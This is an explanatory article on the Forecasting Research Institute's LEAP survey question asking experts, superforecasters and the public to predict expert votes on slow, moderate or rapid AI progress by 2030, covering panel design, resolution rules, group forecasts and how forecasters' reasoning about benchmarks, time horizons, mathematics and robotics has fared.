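# LEAP's Slow, Moderate and Rapid Scenarios for AI Progress by 2030

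## The survey question and its three scenarios

The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios are three short descriptions of what artificial intelligence (AI) might be able to do by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting surveys, wrote them for a survey in summer 2025. In December 2030, a panel of experts will vote on which description is closest to the AI that exists then. FRI asked AI experts, people with a record of accurate forecasting and members of the US public to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario. The most often quoted result is that the AI experts, on average, expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

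### The panel

The question comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of forecasting surveys run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. FRI sends panelists five or six questions about once a month, calls each round a wave, and plans to continue for at least three years. FRI sent out Wave 1 between June and August 2025, according to its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Besides the three scenarios, Wave 1 covered a hard mathematics benchmark, driverless taxis, employment, the cognitive limitations of AI, and how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies.

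FRI sought the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult in four fields. It invited the most-cited AI researchers, stratified by age, and computer scientists with top-rated papers at the leading conferences. It drew economists from the most-cited authors on AI and technology, a standing US panel of economic experts, and conferences on the economics of AI. It also sought people in industry who had worked on the most advanced models or at heavily funded AI companies, and policy research staff at institutions such as Brookings and RAND. FRI also invited the people on TIME magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of influential people in AI, twelve of whom took part, and 172 people whom other invitees had recommended. A total of 339 experts joined: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

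The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, out of 67 whom FRI invited. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Both groups were judged mainly on geopolitical questions, so the title reflects general forecasting skill rather than knowledge of AI. Most of the roughly 1,400 members of the public had put a lot of effort into earlier FRI studies on an online survey platform. FRI later recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people without a college degree because the first round of invitations had brought in too few of them.

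These totals count everyone who completed at least one of the first three waves, so they are upper limits for Wave 1. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the closest published count, with 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in the second round. Murphy and colleagues report that expert numbers fell after the first round, so between 277 and 339 experts answered Wave 1.

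People who accept an invitation like this may differ from those who ignore it. In Wave 1, about 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, compared with 14% of the group FRI set out to reach. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of that group. FRI therefore weights the experts' answers to bring both figures closer to the target, and gives each of the four fields a quarter of the total weight. It weights the public's answers to match the US population and leaves the superforecasters' answers unweighted. According to Murphy and colleagues, the weighting does not change their main conclusions.

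Experts receive about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83 and members of the public $8, with further prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

### The question and its rules

FRI asked respondents to predict, for the end of 2030, "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress "as best matching the general level of AI progress". Each respondent gave one percentage for each scenario, and the three had to add up to 100.

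The first is that a capability counts whether or not it has been adopted. If AI can drive a car anywhere but the law keeps it off the road, that capability still counts. The same goes for work that AI could do but that employers still give to people out of habit or slow planning.

Second, a capability counts only if it is cheap and reliable enough. The computing must cost no more than a suitable professional would have earned in 2025 for the same time on the task, so an AI that does a day's programming can cost no more than a programmer's daily pay. FRI left some room for context on reliability, but the AI must typically do the task at least as dependably as people who did it professionally in 2025.

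The last rule deals with uneven progress. FRI acknowledged that some abilities might advance slowly and others fast, and told respondents to choose the best overall match. The instruction to select the scenario that "you feel best represents your views" is slightly misworded, because it suits someone casting a vote, and respondents were predicting other people's votes.

### The three scenarios

FRI wrote each scenario as a page or less of prose, moving from research and office work to the arts, cars and robots. The table below rearranges that material by domain. A "Level 5" car, the top grade on a standard scale of driving automation, can drive itself on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage.

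| Domain | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall role | Capable assistant | Effective collaborator | Rival to the best human minds, able to surpass them |
| Research | Writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student; rarely finds new, workable solutions to hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants make quick but incremental advances, for example in solar cells or fusion components | Cuts years of research to days, weeks or months; produces bespoke cancer cures or transformative energy-storage materials |
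| Freelance software work | About half of the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints, alongside a human team | Could replace nearly the whole team, if customers have no objection in principle | No human worker does better; the same holds for paralegals and administrative staff |
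| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy human rewriting | A 100,000-word novel that a mainstream publisher could release after normal editing | A novel of Pulitzer or Booker quality, which the AI also turns into a two-hour film |
| Music | A 3-minute song equal, in a blind test, to a major-label release | A 5-minute song equal to the best label releases | An album equal to a Grammy Album of the Year |
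| Planning and management | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour; plans and books a week's family holiday | Rebooks the holiday when flights or weather change; runs multi-day business projects | Runs a publishing house and a film studio as well as highly competent chief executives |
| Driving | No Level 5 cars | Level 5 robo-taxis exist | Level 5 robo-taxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can also go off-road |
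| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any US home, as fast and reliably as most people, without help | Work in any home in the world, follow local customs and repair the plumbing, faster than most people |
| Factory robots | Precise, repetitive tasks that need little adaptation | Switch between tasks without extensive reprogramming | The full range of tasks, including those that need the most dexterity |

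The software row is the easiest to follow because its first two steps both use the length of the job as the measure, though the third uses a comparison with the best specialists. An AI that finishes month-long projects but still does worse than the best specialists would exceed the moderate description and fall short of the rapid one, so a voter would have to choose between them.

A similar problem arises between rows. If AI in 2030 writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms every freelance programmer, but household robots still need a tidy kitchen and a person standing by, some rows will match the rapid scenario and others the slow one. FRI gave the domains no weights, so two panelists who agree on every fact about AI in 2030 could still vote differently. Panelists also have no option outside the three scenarios. One who thinks AI has stalled well below the slow scenario will presumably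 vote for slow, and one who thinks it has gone far beyond the rapid scenario will vote for rapid.

### How the vote will settle the question

To resolve the forecasting question, FRI will ask the LEAP panel, or another expert panel with similar representation, in December 2030: "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to ..." The share of panelists who pick each scenario will become the correct answer, and FRI can then score the 2025 forecasts against it. If the panel's make-up has changed significantly by then, or the panel is no longer available, FRI will recruit a new one in the proportions it specified to respondents in 2025. FRI may well need this fallback, because LEAP's planned minimum of three years runs only to the middle of 2028.

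FRI also promised to collect the votes with a method that rewards honesty. Such methods score a person's answer by comparing it with other people's answers, so they can be used when there is no outside fact to check. When the LEAP paper came out, FRI was still running experiments to choose one.

Murphy and colleagues classify the question as "ground truth", their label for questions that data or commissioned research can settle. The label fits in that anyone can count how many panelists chose rapid, but those choices are judgements, so the procedure is closer to what forecasters call intersubjective resolution, in which a group's later opinion settles a matter that no objective measure covers. In Wave 8, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used this approach again, asking when more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning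 roughly an AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

Since the right answer is a tally, it depends on who votes. FRI told respondents that the panel consisted of experts only, in these proportions:

| Field | Panel as FRI described it to respondents | Experts who joined in Waves 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 40% | 22% |
| Economics | 10% | 20% |
| Industry | 15% | 22% |
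| Policy | 35% | 35% |

The actual panel had about half the promised share of computer scientists and twice the promised share of economists. If half of the computer scientists and a tenth of everyone else voted for rapid in 2030, rapid would get 26% of the vote with the promised mix and 19% with the actual one. It would get 20% if FRI counted the four fields equally, as it does when it averages the experts' forecasts. The resolution text does not specify whether FRI will weight the votes.

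A gap of seven points is large when the whole dispute is about numbers in the teens and twenties. It may never appear, though, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four fields across the first three waves, few of them statistically significant. If the fields also agree in 2030, the mix will hardly affect the count. Careful forecasters would still consider the make-up of the electorate, because it is one of the small, almost legalistic details that could decide the question. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he begins by searching a question for such details.

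### What a single answer means

Each number a respondent enters is a forecast vote share, the percentage of LEAP panelists the respondent expects to choose that scenario in December 2030. A respondent who enters 30 for slow, 50 for moderate and 20 for rapid expects about 30% of the panelists who vote to choose slow, 50% moderate and 20% rapid. A forecast vote share is different from a scenario probability, which is how likely the respondent thinks the scenario is to be the best match for reality.

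Two people with very different beliefs could both answer 30% slow, 50% moderate and 20% rapid. One is certain that the moderate scenario will best describe AI in 2030, so she gives the rapid scenario a probability of zero, but she expects 30% of experts to see less progress than that and 20% to see more. The other has little idea how fast AI will advance and gives slow a 30% chance, moderate 50% and rapid 20%, but he thinks the answer will be so clear by 2030 that the whole panel will vote the same way. He therefore sees a 20% chance that the rapid scenario gets every vote and an 80% chance that it gets none, which makes its expected share 20%.

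Under FRI's scoring, it is sensible for the second person to enter 30/50/20, even though he is sure that result will never occur. FRI scores point estimates by mean squared error, and Murphy and colleagues count a very similar Wave 2 question about panelists' opinions as a point estimate. This rule squares the distance between forecast and outcome, so large misses are penalized far more than small ones, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by entering the average of the outcomes he thinks possible. Both respondents were therefore correct to enter 20 for the same scenario, although she gives that scenario a probability of zero and he gives it 20%. FRI did not ask for that probability separately, but it did ask all respondents to explain their forecasts in writing.

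## How experts, superforecasters and the public divided

All three groups expected the moderate scenario to win the most votes in December 2030. On average, superforecasters expected 14% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, while experts expected 23% and members of the public 26%. Experts expected 28% to choose the slow scenario, which leaves 49% for moderate.

### Averages and spread

The groups' forecasts overlap a good deal. According to Murphy and colleagues, the middle half of the experts expected the rapid scenario to get 10% to 30% of the vote, and the middle half of the public expected 12% to 35%. The top and bottom quarters of the experts were therefore at least 20 points apart, more than twice the nine-point gap between the average expert and the average superforecaster.

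Superforecasters agreed with one another more. The middle half of their answers ran from 5% to 19%, so about three quarters of them expected fewer votes for the rapid scenario than the median expert, who answered 20%. They also tended to predict less progress on other questions. Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts they selected from the first three waves because the answers clearly indicate more or less AI progress. Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts in 69% of the comparisons, predicted less progress in 26% and predicted more in 4%. Some gaps were wide. For example, the median superforecaster expected driverless cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the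 same tendency in a later wave.

Superforecasters have been less accurate about AI than their general record would suggest, which weakens the case for preferring their 14%. Murphy and colleagues point to a 2022 FRI tournament in which about 80 superforecasters expected slower AI progress than a small group of experts did. By 2025 it was clear that both groups had expected far too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

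Forecasts differed little between experts from the four fields. Murphy and colleagues compared each of the six pairs of fields on 68 forecasts and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. They take this as evidence against the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and company employees enthusiastic about it, though they note that splitting the experts into four groups makes real differences harder to detect.

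FRI reports medians for most LEAP questions but means for the scenarios, because each respondent's three percentages add up to 100 and so do the three means. The medians may not. When FRI put the scenarios to its experts again in February 2026, the medians were 23.7, 50.2 and 20.0, which add up to about 94. However, a few very high answers can pull a mean up. In Wave 1 the median for the rapid scenario was three points below the mean among both experts and the public, so the widely quoted 23% is somewhat higher than the typical expert's answer.

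The three-point gap between the public and the experts is small but probably real. Murphy and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 22.1% to 23.7% for the experts' mean and 25.5% to 26.4% for the public's. Both intervals look too narrow. If the middle half of roughly 300 answers spans 20 points, the usual formula gives a margin of at least plus or minus 1.5 points, but the published margin for the experts is 0.8. The public's interval seems too narrow by a similar factor. Doubling the width of both intervals would still leave a narrow gap between them.

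### Why the public's answer stands out

Across the same 68 forecasts, Murphy and colleagues found that the public predicted less AI progress than the experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest. The vote share for the rapid scenario was one of the forecasts where the public did not predict less progress.

The 68 forecasts come from 14 questions. Many of these asked for several dates and several percentiles, so some questions count many times, while the scenario question counts once. A question on drug discovery supplies nine comparisons. The median member of the public expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 2.5% of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2027, compared with 1.6% for the median expert. But for 2040, the public's median forecast was 15%, below the experts' 25%.

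The answers to two other questions make the answer on rapid progress more puzzling. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days, and AI could solve 19% of them at the time of the survey. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of experts expected at least 90%, compared with 6% of the public.

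The other question used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century") and the printing press at level 9 ("technology of the millennium"). On average, experts gave a 63% chance that AI would reach at least level 8 by 2040, and the public gave 43%. For level 9 or above, the averages were 32% and 22%. The public therefore expected less than experts did from AI in both mathematics and society, but expected more votes for the rapid scenario, in which AI can outdo the best human minds.

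FRI's data do not settle why. One plausible explanation is that the scenario question was about how other people would vote, while the other two were about AI itself. Someone who thinks AI is overrated may still expect a panel of AI experts to be impressed by it. That would produce this pattern, but FRI did not ask respondents which scenario they would choose themselves.

Another possibility is that people who are unsure spread their percentages more evenly. An even split would give each scenario 33%, so answers closer to an even split give the rapid scenario a higher percentage. The FrontierMath question gave respondents a current score to start from, but the scenario question had no equivalent.

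Carelessness is a less convincing explanation. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress than the other. But that comparison covered LEAP's questions in general, so it can't rule out confusion over this one.

### A second survey with the same scenarios

FRI used the scenarios again in a survey about the US economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. The scenario question drew answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. These are the average answers:

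| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

Every group put more weight on the slow scenario than LEAP's experts had in the summer, and superforecasters put more weight on it than on the moderate scenario. The public again gave the rapid scenario the highest figure.

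Karger and colleagues asked a different question from LEAP's, so the difference in percentages doesn't show that opinion turned against rapid progress over the winter. They told respondents to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and to give the probability that each scenario would be "the most commonly selected option among the panel of experts". The percentages in the table are therefore the chances that each scenario would get the most votes, while the LEAP percentages are the share of votes each scenario is expected to get.

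The change in wording can make a large difference to the answers. A respondent who is certain that the panel will split 28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid would enter 23 for rapid in Wave 1. In the later survey she should enter zero, because she is certain that moderate will get the largest share. A respondent who expects the whole panel to agree would give the same numbers in both surveys. The new wording should therefore lower the figure for rapid among people who expect a divided panel with rapid in the minority, even if their view of AI has not changed.

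Karger and colleagues also showed respondents the preliminary averages of LEAP's experts from the summer, which were 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. People's answers tend to move towards numbers shown in a question, an effect known as anchoring. If anchoring occurred here, respondents would have given the rapid scenario an even lower probability without seeing the experts' averages.

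FRI then ran a closer comparison by giving the LEAP panel a shortened version of the economic survey, including the scenarios, between February 9 and March 2, 2026. This is the only repeat of the 2030 scenario forecasts that FRI has clearly reported. The next table compares the three rounds, showing medians for the rapid scenario with the interquartile range in brackets. The superforecasters' figure for summer 2025 is a mean.

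| Group | LEAP, summer 2025 (share of votes) | Karger and colleagues (chance of coming first) | LEAP, February 2026 (chance of coming first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 20% (10–30) | 10% (5–20) | 20% (10–30) |
| Superforecasters | mean 14% (5–19) | 10% (5–15) | 15% (10–28) |
| Public | 23% (12–35) | 19% (5–25) | 20% (15–29) |

The questions behind the last two columns presumably had the same wording, but LEAP's experts still gave the rapid scenario twice the probability that experts in the economic survey did. This could be partly because economists made up 57% of the experts in the economic survey and only 23% in LEAP. That can't be the whole explanation, because the median economist also gave 20% in LEAP and 10% in the economic survey. Karger and colleagues suggest that the people sampled may differ in other ways, and that timing may have mattered, since some of their respondents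 answered as early as October.

The kind of economist surveyed may also matter, because people who have chosen to study AI may well expect more from it. LEAP leaned towards economists who study AI, while Karger and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of economists who work on AI, economists who work on growth and technology, and economists who are simply well known.

Among experts in the February round, the median computer scientist gave the rapid scenario 15%, the median economist 20% and the median respondent from industry or policy 23%. These groups are small and their answers range widely, but computer scientists were, if anything, the least inclined to expect the rapid scenario.

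Comparing LEAP's two rounds is harder because FRI changed the wording between them. The experts' median and interquartile range for the rapid scenario stayed the same. Perhaps their view of AI had not changed and they treated the two questions as interchangeable, or perhaps they had become more optimistic and the new wording hid it. The answers for the slow scenario fit the first explanation slightly better. Asking which scenario will turn out to be right tends to produce confident answers, and in the economic survey the middle half of experts ranged from 18% to 60% on slow. In LEAP the range was only 12% to 31%, as if many panelists were still estimating shares of a vote.

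The evidence suggests that superforecasters really did come to see the rapid scenario as more likely. Their upper quartile rose from 19% to 28%, even though a switch to forecasting the chance that a scenario comes first should, if anything, have lowered the forecasts of a group that gave it such low odds. The public's median for the rapid scenario fell from 23% to 20%, the same as the experts' median, so the public's forecast was no longer higher than the experts' in LEAP.

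Karger and colleagues used the scenario probabilities in the economic survey to separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about the economy. They found that differences between the scenarios account for only about 5% of the variation in the experts' forecasts of US growth to 2030. Two economists who both expect rapid progress can still disagree widely about its economic effects.

### Later movement

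In Wave 8, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question about AI's impact by 2040. It compared the answers of people who had taken part in both rounds, 264 of them experts or superforecasters:

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
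| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts the most, as they seem to have done on the rapid scenario, and closed about half of their gap with the experts. Their most common top choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by spring 2026. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

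About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. The scale measures AI's effect on society in 2040, so a rise on it can't be converted into a number of votes for a scenario about capabilities in 2030.

Wave 8 included a question on when the rapid scenario would arrive, but FRI's summary of the wave gives no result for it. The closest published figures concern artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this will happen by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of a 20% chance that most panelists will agree by 2039 that AGI exists.

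That can be consistent with 23% for rapid by 2030, because an expert can expect a minority of the panel to choose rapid in 2030 and still think it will take decades for a majority to agree that AGI exists. The definitions also differ. AGI has to excel in every mainly non-physical occupation, but can cost up to five times as much as human labour.

Since then, FRI has mostly used the scenarios as conditions for other forecasts, asking what would happen if progress by 2030 were slow or rapid. In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The next wave covered benefits, and in FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted that US life expectancy would reach 85 years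 by 2100 after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress. Respondents to such questions take the scenario as given, so their answers do not show how likely they think it is.

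## The reasons forecasters gave and how they have held up

In their written explanations, forecasters who expected many votes for the rapid scenario mostly cited the speed of recent progress, while those who expected few listed obstacles that could slow further progress. By December 2026, developments in mathematics and software had fit the first group's reasoning better, and developments in driving had fit the second group's.

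### How FRI presented the reasons

Respondents wrote 1.7 million words of explanation across the first three waves, according to Murphy and colleagues. Experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 of them, and expert explanations averaged 92 words. For each question, FRI sorted the arguments by theme, contrasted those behind high and low forecasts, and printed a few explanations at greater length. People and language models scored the explanations for prizes. FRI keeps the scoring criteria secret so that respondents can't tailor their answers to them.

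FRI's summaries use phrases such as "many", "some" and "a common sentiment" without giving counts, so they show which arguments people made but not how common each one was. The longer examples don't show this either. For the scenario question, FRI printed three arguing for slow progress, two for moderate and three for rapid, although respondents expected moderate to win the most votes.

### Scaling and the time-horizon trend

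Respondents drew opposite conclusions from the years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. One expert wrote that nothing in those two and a half years justified expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the progress of the last three years "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow.

This reflected a dispute about method. The optimists argued that larger models, more data and more computing power had brought steady gains and would continue to. The sceptics thought large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, could not reach even the moderate scenario without a "massive paradigm shift".

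The optimists' most concrete evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI models' "time horizons" on software tasks. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. One respondent read METR's results as showing that time horizons were growing 4- to 10-fold a year, and expected AI to do weeks or months of work by the late 2020s.

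In August 2025 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The slow scenario's software threshold, about half of all 8-hour jobs, corresponds to a 50% horizon of 8 hours. The moderate scenario's threshold is almost all jobs of up to 5 days. An 80% horizon of 40 hours is a reasonable stand-in for it, because a model succeeds more often on shorter jobs.

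The table applies both of the respondent's growth rates and adds a slower one, based on the long-run doubling time of about 210 days that ryan_greenblatt (2025) gives in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

| Growth per year | Slow threshold reached | Moderate threshold reached | 80% horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | August 2026 | May 2029 | 280 hours (7 weeks of work) |
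| 4-fold | July 2026 | November 2028 | 740 hours (over 4 months) |
| 10-fold | February 2026 | August 2027 | 105,000 hours (about 50 years) |

Even at the slowest rate, AI would reach the moderate threshold well before the end of 2030. The rapid scenario requires AI to match or beat every human freelancer, and none of the rates can show that it will. Another respondent also expected AI to handle weeks or months of work by 2030, but thought this "mostly seems like the moderate progress world".

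Growth since then has been at least as fast as the respondent expected. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. In January Cotra had predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by early March that already looked much too low. In May METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, 7.4 times GPT-5's figure nine months earlier, which is growth of about 14-fold a year.

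These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because, as METR (2026) acknowledged in January, it has few tasks that the latest models still fail. METR also changed its set of tasks that month, so the 2025 and 2026 values are not strictly comparable.

The growth rate is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons grow 4-fold a year, an error of that size would move the dates in the table by about seven months.

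However, equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens forecasts based on the years when models' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes, but it doesn't explain away the recent rise in the 80% horizon, nearly all of which came above 30 minutes.

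*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, predicts that the trend will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and argues that this training can no longer expand so quickly once it takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. By contrast, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, shortened their estimates of the current doubling time in 2026, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

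LEAP's experts seem to expect a sharp slowdown. In Wave 8, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the best 80% horizon would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Mythos result nearly matched both forecasts before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

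Respondents to the same survey predicted when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The horizon would reach 8 hours in January 2027 if it grew 4-fold a year from the May figure.

### Mathematics

The median expert in Wave 1 expected AI to solve 31% of FrontierMath by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. The actual figure at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark. In a separate AI Digest survey of 421 people, the median forecast was 40%. Most of those respondents expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2040.

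Todd found that models had reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert had given a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 93% by the end of 2030.

The optimists were clearly right on this benchmark. They had argued that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were new and still improving quickly. They also pointed out that computers can check many mathematical answers, which makes it easy to reward a model for getting them right. Sceptics replied that the fastest gains were over and that good training data was scarce. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics.

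In Wave 2, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Only one had been solved when the experts answered, between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of experts put the 2030 figure at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

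The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about how prime numbers are distributed, was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. Many optimists had relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem. Later reports identified that problem as Navier–Stokes, which is about fluids. But one respondent had singled out the Riemann hypothesis as especially well suited to exploration with AI.

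One proof weakens the argument that AI could only apply known techniques and lacked the creativity for problems this deep. It doesn't refute a 20% forecast, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. FRI can't resolve the question until the Clay institute reports a solution. If people found the solution with AI's help, a majority of a panel of five specialists must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

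### AI improving AI

Some respondents expected rapid progress because AI would speed up its own development. Better models would write better code and run more experiments, which would produce still better models. A sceptic argued that the remaining bottlenecks would matter more as everything else sped up, just as a blocked Suez Canal would be more costly if world shipping surged. If programming takes up half the time of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before.

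Evidence from 2026 supports both arguments. Coding has advanced faster than experts expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted in late 2025 that AI would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though on a set of only 15 problems.

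METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

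Newsroom America also describes a heavily redacted METR study from earlier that month, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, AI is already speeding up its own development considerably, even though it still can't take over deciding what to research.

### Data, computing and energy

Sceptics expected shortages of training data, computing power and above all electricity. One called energy the likely "rate-limiter for progress in general". Optimists replied that competition would push companies and countries to pay for whatever was needed.

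The panel's forecasts lean towards the optimists, since most panelists thought the industry would find a great deal more power. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030, about seven times its share when the forecast was made. In Wave 4, the median expert also expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

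Some respondents suspected a bubble, and funding could still run out. So far, however, revenue has grown faster than even enthusiasts predicted. The AI Digest's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI puts the actual figure at $30.4 billion.

Progress could still stall before 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes an OECD scenario in which progress halts after 2025 because of diminishing returns from larger training runs, limited computing power, a fall in investment or a lack of new algorithms. Results from METR and FrontierMath show that progress had not halted by autumn 2026.

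### Reliability

Many sceptics accepted that AI would do impressive things but doubted that it would do them reliably. This matters because FRI's rules require AI to be as reliable as a 2025 professional.

The length of task that a model can complete depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. By METR's figures, when Opus 4.6 could complete about half of tasks that take people 12 hours, no model had an 80% horizon (the length of task it can complete 80% of the time) longer than 1.5 hours. Employers would expect a professional to succeed more than 80% of the time on many jobs, and requiring a higher success rate would shorten the models' horizons further. However, people also fail at some of METR's tasks, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for those failures raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

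Reliability is therefore a good reason to expect AI to reach the thresholds later than a 50% horizon would suggest, but a weaker reason to expect it not to reach them at all, because the 80% horizon has also been growing quickly.

### Robots and cars

Respondents came closest to agreeing on robotics. A roboticist expected sensors, communication delays and other practical problems to hold robots back "regardless of how good the brain is". Most people who favoured the moderate scenario acknowledged that robotics is difficult. One respondent who expected rapid progress in most areas thought robots would probably only reach the level described in the moderate scenario.

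Sceptics often cited driverless cars, because companies had spent more than 15 years and $100 billion on them and were still expanding slowly. Optimists pointed to Waymo, whose driverless taxis had a good safety record and whose rides were more than doubling every year.

The sceptics have done better on driverless cars. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports more than half a million rides a week, compared with 250,000 in April 2025. That is about 0.5% of US ride-hailing trips, based on FRI's estimate of 13.6 million trips a day. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7% of trips in 2027, and the median superforecaster expected 2%.

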